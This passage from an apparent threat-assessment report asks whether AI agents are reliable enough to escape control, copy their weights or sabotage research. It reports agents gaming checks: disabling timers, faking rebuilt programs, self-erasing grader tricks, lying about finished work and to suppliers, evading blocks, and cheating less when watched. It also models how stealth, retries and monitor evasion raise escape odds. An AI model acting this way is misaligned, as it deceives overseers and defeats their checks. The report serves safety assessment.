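Even the 80% horizon is a less direct measurement than it appears. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. As METR (2026) acknowledges, an agent that improves at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes also falls within the range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found little change in difficulty, so a small change in its success rate could move the horizon a lot. One reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

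OpenAI's internal figures provide a rough check on more recent agents. If an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. The two figures may not describe exactly the same tasks, and impossible assignments would widen the gap, but the model errs in the same direction as it did for GPT-5. The constant failure rate probably doesn't fit current agents, so 8.7 hours and 23 minutes are better read as optimistic estimates.

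### Trying again

Repeated attempts can make up for unreliability when an agent can check its answers. By the formula behind RepliBench's pass@10 score, an agent with a 50% success rate per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. At a 10% success rate, it needs 44 attempts to reach the same chance.

However, attempts by the same model aren't independent. On the tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, repeated attempts would help only with the third where its results were mixed, so its success rate would level off at about 67% no matter how many attempts it made.

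Checking each step helps far more than repeating the whole task. The agent with p = 0.99 needed about 23,000 attempts on average to complete 1,000 steps. Suppose it can check each step reliably, undo a failure and try that step once more. Both tries fail once in 10,000 steps, so the agent completes all 1,000 steps 90% of the time. This takes about 1% more work than a single attempt at the whole task.

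When nobody can check an answer directly, a scaffold can have several copies of the model vote. If each copy is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of eleven copies is right 92% of the time. But if each copy is right only 40% of the time and the wrong ones all give the same answer, the majority is right just 25% of the time, so voting does worse than a single copy. Voting also requires answers that the scaffold can compare, such as numbers. If eleven copies each write a plan for a research project, the plans will all be different.

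METR suggested that a vote among 1,000 attempts might make Opus 4 reliable on hour-long software tasks. Those tasks are a favourable case because software can be tested. An agent trying to predict how an investigator will react has no test to run, and a vote among its copies may not help because they probably share the same misconceptions.

Repetition fails altogether if the first failure alerts defenders. To see how much this matters, divide the outcomes of an attempt into three. It succeeds with probability s, fails noticeably with probability a, or fails without anyone noticing. Only an unnoticed failure lets the agent try again. If it keeps trying until something else happens, its chance of eventually succeeding is

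s ÷ (s + a)

Stealth can make up for a lack of reliability by giving an agent more attempts. For example, an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or alerts defenders has about a 5% chance of success overall if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of alerting them. If the chance of alerting them is only 1% per attempt, its overall chance rises to 50%, although it is no better at the task itself.

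### Weeks of work on MirrorCode

MirrorCode, the benchmark in which agents recreate programs without their source code, provides the clearest case of agents completing very long tasks because they can check their progress. Epoch AI developed it with METR. Its 25 programs range from simple utilities to interpreters and cryptography. The new program's output has to match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees.

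One of the programs, gotree, is a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to recreate it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251.

This would have looked very unlikely under the half-life model. If Opus 4.7 had the same 12-hour horizon as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, its chance of completing even two 40-hour weeks of work would have been about 1%. One successful program is weak evidence, but Opus 4.7 also led the benchmark with a score of 56%, according to The Decoder.

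Exact tests probably explain much of the difference. An agent that gets one command wrong can compare the outputs, change the code and run the test again. The agent loses a few minutes, and the commands that already work are unaffected. A project that takes a person weeks becomes a long series of small problems, each followed by a check.

A large computing budget also helps. According to The Decoder, many programming benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, while a single run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600. An agent tested on a small budget might look much less capable than it is.

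Some of the success may come from memory, because the original programs are public and were probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorisation. Models recreated several programs without showing any, and failed at others they appeared to have memorised, so memory can't fully explain the results. Every model failed at the most complex programs.

METR's examples of work where progress is easy to verify include recreating programs, finding security flaws, and making code faster. Finding security flaws is the most relevant to threat scenarios, since an agent can often test whether a flaw is real without waiting for someone else to confirm it.

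### What success rate does a scenario need?

Agents need very little reliability in scenarios that tolerate failure. A 6% success rate might be enough for the self-copying agents in the Palisade experiments, for example. Even under the most pessimistic curve in the table, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed that often at tasks that take a person 108 hours.

If the same agent has one chance to copy its weights out of a well-monitored company and wants to be 99% sure of success, it can manage only tasks that take a human 3 to 23 minutes, depending on the curve. Even 23 minutes is about 280 times shorter than the feasible task in the first scenario. These figures come from ordinary software tasks, so the limit for covert work could be even shorter.

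The 99% figure shouldn't reassure a developer much, though, because an AI might go ahead with much worse odds. A 10% chance of an irreversible theft would be alarming whether or not the AI thought it was worth trying. To argue that an attempt is safe to ignore, the developer would need to show that its chance of success is tiny, for instance below 1 in 1,000.

Time horizons are poor evidence for such a claim. With a constant failure rate, the agent's success rate would fall to 1 in 1,000 on tasks of about 270 hours. It would reach that level at about 850 hours with the declining rate, and at about 130,000 hours, or more than 60 working years, with METR's logistic curve. The estimates differ this much because the data contain little information about very rare successes. A developer would do better to test the scenario's particular steps than to rely on its total length.

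Even in the single-attempt scenario, an agent may not have to get everything right on the first try. It could prepare much of the technical part where mistakes are harmless and check it before doing anything that others could see. It would need near-perfect reliability only for the rest, which might be a small part of the plan. An agent that is reliable for only a few minutes at a time might therefore still be able to carry out a long and complicated plan.

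## Can agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

Agents are good at repairing mistakes that produce a quick, clear signal, such as a failed test. They are much worse at noticing mistakes that nothing flags, and on very hard tasks they often hide a failure instead of fixing it. They probably do this mostly because of how developers train them, so this weakness would be a poor safeguard against an AI pursuing its own aim.

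### What repair does to the odds

Small errors compound quickly over a long task if an agent doesn't repair them. To repair one, it has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, undo the damage and return to its plan. After spending an hour fixing a broken installation, for example, it still has to remember why it needed the program.

Suppose an agent slips at a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those slips. Only e(1 − r) of the steps then end the attempt, and the chance of completing n steps is

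P = [1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

An agent that slips on 1% of steps makes about five slips in 500 steps. It completes all 500 steps about 0.7% of the time if it repairs none of its slips, 61% of the time if it repairs 90% of them, and 95% of the time if it repairs 99%.

A high repair rate is hard to achieve because all four stages have to succeed. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the agent repairs about 81% of its slips (0.95⁴) and completes all 500 steps 40% of the time. Repairing 99% of slips would require a success rate of about 99.75% at every stage. An agent that notices only half its slips would complete all 500 steps at most about 8% of the time, however good it is at fixing the ones it notices.

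Some slips cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or alerting an investigator. In this table, the slip rate stays at 1% and the number of steps at 500, while the share of slips that cannot be undone varies.

| Share of recoverable slips repaired | No slips unrecoverable | 5% unrecoverable | 20% unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 61% | 48% | 25% |
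| 99% | 95% | 74% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 78% | 37% |

The bottom row shows the most that better repair can achieve. If a fifth of slips are unrecoverable, going from 99% repair to perfect repair adds only about two percentage points. The agent can do better than that only by slipping less often or by arranging its work so that its slips happen where it can undo them.

Rogue deployments leave little room for error. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video essay from a careers nonprofit, explains that a rogue agent would have to get a long chain of actions right without one catastrophic mistake. If anyone became suspicious, its transcripts, credentials and computing records would all have to be consistent with one another.

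### When errors lead to more errors

A model rereads the record of its own work, including its mistakes, and those mistakes can make it perform worse on later steps even after it has repaired them. The formula assumes that repaired mistakes have no such effect.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistakes would be slips in execution. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a list of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

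All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in the main comparison had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories. Even with a history of only correct answers, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Inserting wrong answers reduced accuracy further, and the drop grew with the number of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. It probably occurs because models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so errors in the history make further errors more likely.

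Larger models handled long histories better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got steadily worse as the share of errors in it rose.

Reasoning kept earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking and used up their context windows. Removing old turns from the context worked better, but an agent can do that only when it no longer needs them.

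The effect could greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a long task. If earlier mistakes raised its slip rate from 1% to 2% throughout the 500 steps, and it still repaired 90% of its slips, its chance of success would fall from 61% to 37%.

Newer work suggests that reasoning only partly solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each one, then solve the problem themselves. Scores across eight kinds of task typically fell by 10 to 20%. One small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, dropped from 52% to 18% on a set of competition maths problems after seeing one failed solution. The strongest models lost much less. Across four sets of maths problems, GPT-5's largest drop was about six points and Gemini 3 Pro's was about four.

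Telling a model that a draft was wrong didn't stop the draft from influencing its new attempts. On a number puzzle where researchers could compare the structure of two solutions, new attempts stayed closer to the failed draft than attempts made from scratch did. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy declined, while the accuracy of a vote among fresh attempts kept improving.

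The two papers tested different things, though their findings on reasoning models seem to disagree. In the adding task, a model could ignore its old answers, but Cheng and colleagues required models to study a failed attempt at the same problem they had to solve, which is much closer to repairing a mistake.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related effect in seven open models answering multiple-choice science questions. When the conversation already contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of them, and the models became more confident.

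A scaffold can reduce the problem by giving the job to a fresh copy of the model with a short, clean summary. But the summary has to include what failed and why, or the new copy may make the same mistake. If the first copy misunderstood the cause, its summary will pass on the misunderstanding.

### What happened to the vending machines

Early agents in Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine, failed at finding the cause of their mistakes. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices and keeps the machine full. Each task is easy, but it is hard to keep doing all of them for months.

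*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ran the first version of the benchmark five times with each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, and the one person who tried the benchmark finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476.

Bad runs usually began with a trivial misunderstanding. A supplier would confirm a delivery date, and the agent would try to stock the machine that morning and fail because the goods had not arrived yet. A person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon. The agents noticed the failure but settled on a wrong explanation and acted on it.

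In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee kept appearing, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sent increasingly furious demands, shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked its storage only once, before they came. Agents rarely recovered from these episodes. One Gemini model did after hundreds of messages, when it reread an old email and noticed the date.

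Running out of memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models, the day memory filled up had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.17).

The best current agents avoid this kind of breakdown. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder test of recovery, in which deliveries may come late, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, and the top models worked at a steady pace all year with no sign of decline.

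Agents sometimes respond to setbacks dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which a supplier refused Claude Opus 5.5 a discount. The model then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. All three models in that test lied to suppliers, although another model, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

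A good final balance is only indirect evidence of good recovery. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An agent that finds a cheap supplier early can finish with a good balance despite many later mistakes.

A strong model can still misjudge what has gone wrong. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on a benchmark in which models run a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the benchmark, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the designers had planted those problems, but it placed such small orders that it missed out on wholesale prices.

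Results with real money are much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, and none earned anything in 72 hours. Most told their scaffold to pause for much of that time. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It got round the block by invoicing strangers for $12,431 of work it had never done, which shows persistence but would soon get a business into more serious trouble than the block itself.

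Andon Labs gave newer models a similar challenge in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the 15 businesses made 12 sales in total. All of them lost money over the 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little. Three days is too short to judge whether an agent can recover from a bad start, since plenty of good businesses lose money for longer.

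### Mistakes that Mythos Preview didn't check for

Some of the most detailed evidence on whether models notice their mistakes comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic explains why it didn't think the model could replace its researchers, even though the model had passed nearly all of its automated tests of research skill. One of 18 surveyed staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. As with Opus 4.6, staff reported that the model had trouble with ambiguous week-long tasks, and they listed verification and following instructions as other weaknesses.

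Anthropic also published three examples. In the first, a user asked for a technical tutorial and caught four factual errors in it. The user twice asked the model to check its facts and still found mistakes. The model had also reported that a training run was complete because it had read the target number of steps as the number finished. Each time the user questioned something, the model worked out the right answer, but it hadn't checked before writing.

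In the second example, a user asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. Mythos Preview correctly answered that it does, but made up a reason for a piece of code. It then reconsidered and said, just as confidently, that the interface would reject them, relying on a rule it remembered from old documentation. The user asked it to test this, and one quick test showed that its first answer had been right and that it had introduced the error while trying to correct itself.

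The repair formula leaves out the possibility that an agent also "repairs" steps that were correct, in which case checking more often can make its work worse. Suppose an agent reviews 500 steps, 495 of them correct, and wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones. It adds about five new mistakes, as many as it started with.

In the third example, the user wanted some code to run faster. After finishing the real work, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, hoping for a better measurement. Its notes described one batch as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". The notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a stray result of 7.473 as its new best.

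Anthropic chose these cases because they illustrated weaknesses, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. But Anthropic considered them typical of problems that several employees had worked on full-time for months, and it didn't expect persistent feedback or better elicitation to solve those problems in general.

### Cheating on hard tasks

METR's examples of agents cheating or misreporting their work on hard tasks come from published reports, private disclosures by companies and its own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task that METR had made especially hard, according to the Frontier Risk Report, as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

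In one case, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster disabled the timer instead. Another had to recreate a program from scratch, and its "new" version secretly ran the original in the background. Some agents hid what they had done. One tricked the software that checked its answer to a cryptographic puzzle and designed the trick to erase itself afterwards.

Cheating is much rarer on ordinary work, and companies report lower rates. It becomes common when a task is very hard or impossible. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model.

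### Is it a lack of ability or a bad habit?

If agents hide failures because they can't fix them, the same inability would also limit an AI pursuing its own goal. But that AI might not be limited if agents hide failures because training has taught them to please whoever grades their work. For example, an AI that wants a working copy of itself on another computer gains nothing by faking a message that the copy is running.

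The cheating is evidence that agents have some ability to recover from mistakes. To disable a timer, an agent has to notice that its honest attempt is too slow, work out what the test measures and find another way to get the result. Those are most of the stages of recovery, though the agent uses them to improve its score instead of doing the task. In another of METR's cases, Opus 4.6 had to use a particular model through an account that had run out of credit. It found a free model elsewhere online and used that. This broke the instructions, but for an agent pursuing its own aim it would count as a successful repair.

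Training is a plausible cause of the habit. Whenever a grader accepts an agent's solution, training reinforces whatever the agent did to produce it, including any undetected cheating. As tasks become harder to check, the agent has more opportunities to succeed by cheating.

An experiment from November 2026 supports this explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts. When the prompt included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%).

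Fable 5.2 could therefore hold back in many of the cases where it would otherwise have cheated. This suggests the cheating is a disposition, at least in this model. The model may still have been unable to do the task properly, since an agent can also avoid cheating by failing honestly. The experiment was small and quick, and peralice called the findings tentative. In other tests, Fable 5.2 misdescribed numbers in its own solutions.

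Disposition can't explain every mistake, though. Mythos Preview had nothing to gain by misreading a training run or replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Failed drafts also cause errors even after a model knows the drafts are wrong, which looks like another limit on ability. An AI with its own aim would presumably make such mistakes too.

Bad habits could also hinder a hostile AI that works through copies of itself. Suppose an agent divides a job among ten copies, and each has a 10% chance of falsely reporting success. If these errors are independent, all ten reports will be true only about 35% of the time. The agent would have to check its copies' work, but it might share the copies' reluctance to check.

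How much this would limit a threat depends on the feedback the agent gets. The same METR report found that agents were much weaker where trial and error was difficult or risky. An agent installing a copy of itself can test the copy by sending it a message, but an agent hiding from an investigator may not learn of its mistake until its account stops working.

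## Can agents cope with situations that are new to them?

The best agents can now learn an unfamiliar environment in fewer actions than a typical person, as long as its rules stay fixed and they can see the results of what they do. They are weaker at open-ended goals, where they may wait months to find out whether they chose well. There is much less evidence about how they would cope with an opponent who adapts to them.

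### Three kinds of novelty

Someone starting a new job may face all of these problems. She has to learn the company's software, decide which projects deserve her time, and respond when a competitor cuts its prices to match hers. She can learn the software by trial and error, because it won't adapt to counter her. Trial and error helps little in choosing projects, because the results arrive too late. What she learns about the competitor may stop being true once she acts on it.

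The same problems come up at different points in replication and sabotage.

| Kind of novelty | In replication | In sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar environment | Installing a copy on a machine with unexpected hardware or software | Learning a company's internal systems |
| Open-ended goal | Deciding how a population of copies should support itself and grow | Judging which safety experiments matter most |
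| Opponent who changes tactics | Keeping copies running once people start removing them | Staying hidden after an investigation begins |

Some scenarios involve very little novelty. For example, an agent that repeatedly does its assigned research slightly badly stays in familiar surroundings and doesn't have to choose targets. A rogue deployment that lasts for months probably involves all three kinds of novelty.

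The replication experiments mostly tested agents in unfamiliar environments, with mixed results. The worm exploited flaws disclosed after its model was trained, but one of the Qwen models in the Palisade tests succeeded less than half as often on machines with different flaws.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests how well an agent learns an unfamiliar environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks and contests on general reasoning, released it in March 2026. According to the blogger ddxgz, the benchmark has 135 games, and the foundation keeps some of them private to make the scores harder to exploit.

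The games are turn-based puzzles with no instructions and no stated goal. The agent takes an action, sees how the scene changes and gradually works out what the objects do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it. The games need only very basic knowledge, so facts a model has read help little. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands as real-world tasks, including planning and adaptation, in a simpler form.

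To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for each level as the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

The first models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and so did the next releases. NBot's *What are the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) lists 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude 4.6. Of the later models, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

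Part of the reason was the scoring. Critics pointed out that it squared the ratio of human actions to the agent's, so an agent that took ten times as many actions as the human to solve a level scored only 1% for it. But models also failed to finish many levels. As late as July, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first of the six levels in one game.

Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, and that ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored above 97%.

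### How much of the gain was memory?

Much of the final improvement came from the scaffold. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An alternative scaffold uses the model provider's software, which preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the alternative. It scored 96.7% with the alternative even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

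OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve old problems in mathematics but did badly at simple puzzle games. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history, the model's score tripled, and it completed all six levels of the game where other models had got stuck.

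The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official scaffold had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings was the fairest way to compare models.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is therefore a rise from below 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months. That is still a very large improvement, and better memory can't explain all of it.

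ARC Prize has good reasons to report both figures, but the higher one is more relevant to a threat assessment because an agent's capability includes its scaffold. An agent that had left its provider's computers would have to supply its own memory system, which may not be very hard. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 contest on these games with a score of 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. The winning paper described a scaffold that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search that history with code.

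Cheaper models do much worse on the foundation's own leaderboard. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%, respectively. A self-copying agent on cheap hardware would probably have to use a small model, so the best models' scores may greatly overstate how well it would adapt.

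### Learning with fewer mistakes

GPT-6 Astra learned the games by turning them into rules. It kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which actions it planned to take, in a shorthand it had invented for the game. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs to fight and to predict the patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened.

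With the provider's software, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually needed about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they solved a game.

This efficiency could matter for stealth. Suppose an agent has to try 50 actions to learn how an unfamiliar network works, and each action has an independent 1% chance of alerting defenders. The agent has about a 39% chance of alerting them before it finishes learning. If it needs only 24 actions, that chance falls to about 21%. In a game, a wrong move only wastes a turn, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell which experiments are safe to try.

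ARC Prize is careful not to overstate the result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same circumstances. Their format is also familiar, because developers have had public examples to study since March.

### METR's judgment tasks

The most relevant recent evidence on open-ended goals is METR's November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues also reported the 27-hour time horizon. They added tasks in which a model has to decide what is good without a program to check its work.

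In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. This is a fair example of research judgment, because an evaluation can run perfectly and still measure nothing of interest. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The same article reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own wording is less negative and suggests that the newest models are close to acceptable.

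In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of arguments that people have already rated. METR (2026) used it to test Opus 5.5 in September. A model that understands every sentence can still do badly on such a task, for instance by giving a high rating to a fluent argument that doesn't support its conclusion.

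METR's 2026 tests of earlier models show more clearly what weak judgment looks like. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, and it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

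An agent planning sabotage would have to make similar choices. If it can't tell which of a company's results matter, it may take a large risk to corrupt an experiment whose results nobody uses. But METR's tasks measure research judgment, and a model could improve at designing evaluations without getting better at anticipating what an investigator will notice.

### Why checkable work improves faster

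One explanation for the weakness is that developers train models mainly on work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's attempts, and a program can run code against tests thousands of times an hour. A program can't easily score a new research direction, because the result may take a year and experts may still disagree about it.

Recent trends fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. Epoch AI noted that recent training had not focused on that setup, but there was also too little older data to detect a change reliably.

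Even in programming, an automatic check may cover only part of what makes work good. METR's *Notes* summarises a study from March 2026 in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed the tests on a well-known benchmark. Earlier work by METR also found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Missing information is unlikely to be the cause, because METR's *Research Update* (2025) used public software projects whose developers discuss their work openly, and its researchers checked by hand that none of the tasks required private knowledge.

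But models may not yet be good at a task that is easy to check. A computer can grade ARC-AGI-3 perfectly, yet the best models scored below 1% in the spring. Automatic grading makes a skill easier to train, but a model may still do badly until its developer trains that skill or improves the scaffold.

### What the mathematics results imply

Open mathematical problems are a good test of this explanation because nobody has solved them, but a computer can verify their answers. AI should do badly on them if novelty itself is the obstacle, but could do very well if the main difficulty is checking.

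AI did very well in mathematics in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

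These results rule out the idea that models can only repeat solutions they have already seen. They support the explanation based on checking but don't prove it, because mathematics also differs from research judgment in that its problems are fully stated in advance and its rules never change. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers made a similar distinction, observing that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once people had formalised them.

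The results also don't show how much of the judgment came from people. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude outpaced him near the end. Someone had to decide that a problem was worth attempting, which was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had recommended it for more than a century.

Mathematical work can be checked during training, which lets a developer reward good attempts, and during an attempt, which lets a model discard a mistaken step and try another. An agent hiding from an investigator might have had feedback in training, if its developer or someone else had trained it against simulated investigators, but it usually wouldn't get any during the attempt, because a real investigator doesn't announce that an action looked suspicious. Good results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that an agent could stay hidden,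 even if training could improve its judgment.

### A lasting limit or a lag?

Researchers disagree about how long the weakness will last. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more sceptical case. When models design experiments or suggest research ideas, people often have to make major changes before the results are good enough. Developers could train models with AI judges, human preferences or simulated research, but the post argues that these substitutes are unlikely to be enough.

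In a 2025 discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter who had used models on METR's own code said that the gap between their performance on well-defined tasks and on that work was growing. The commenter also saw the models' habit of cheating as a sign that reinforcement learning could teach behaviour with little value in realistic work.

Judgment has been improving, which is evidence that the lag is temporary. METR's rating of evaluation design rose from clearly below its bar to borderline above it in a year. ARC-AGI-3 looked like a basic weakness in the spring, but better models and better memory together had nearly removed it by September. If poor judgment on long projects comes partly from forgetting why earlier attempts failed, better memory may help with that too.

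Research inside AI companies offers some support for the same view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz emphasises METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would stop further acceleration.

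That finding doesn't show that models have good judgment, because people may still be choosing the directions while AI does more of the work. METR (2026) was also more cautious about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, to be able to fully automate AI research.

Agents' difficulty with new situations seems more likely to be a lag than a permanent limit, since the ratings have already improved. How long the lag will last is much less clear. Two ratings in words aren't enough to calculate a rate of improvement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

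Agents' judgment could also improve enough to be dangerous while falling further behind their other skills. A threat scenario requires some fixed amount of judgment, so a widening gap is not reassuring. Suppose agents can now handle checkable tasks eight times as long as the judgment tasks they can handle, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months for checkable tasks and every seven months for judgment tasks. The gap would grow from 8 times to about 25 times within a year, but after 21 months agents could handle judgment tasks as long as the checkable tasks they can handle today.

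### Opponents who respond

None of these results comes from a test against an opponent who learns from the agent's behaviour. The patrols in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules, so a guard doesn't change its route after the agent slips past. METR's judgment tasks have no opponent. Better memory and research judgment might help against a human investigator, but an agent could also become too confident in a pattern that the investigator had already changed.

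Tests of whether models can evade monitors come closer to answering this question. In August 2025, METR found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade them. By October, its researchers had found that even small models could learn to evade larger models acting as monitors, although harder tasks were easier for monitors to detect. This suggests that training could make models somewhat better at evasion. It doesn't show what would happen if the people running the monitor studied each failure and improved the monitor.

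Anthropic's password test, which no recent model passed reliably, included an investigator who could respond to the model. But that investigator could use only words, whereas people investigating a rogue deployment could also search records, change permissions and set traps. The agents that METR assessed inside AI companies in early 2026 were weak at understanding what such an adversary would do.

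To see why defenders' responses matter, suppose an agent knows five ways to hide its activity, and each works an average of four times before defenders notice it. If they change nothing and the agent survives being noticed, it can keep using all five. If they block each method as soon as they notice it, the agent gets about 20 uses in total. To continue, it then has to invent a new method at least once every four uses, with little evidence about why the old ones failed.

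Training against a responsive opponent is possible in principle. Programs became better than any person at Go by playing against themselves, so their opponents improved as they did. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while an investigator can bring in a colleague, ask for a second set of records or turn the computers off.

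## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show?

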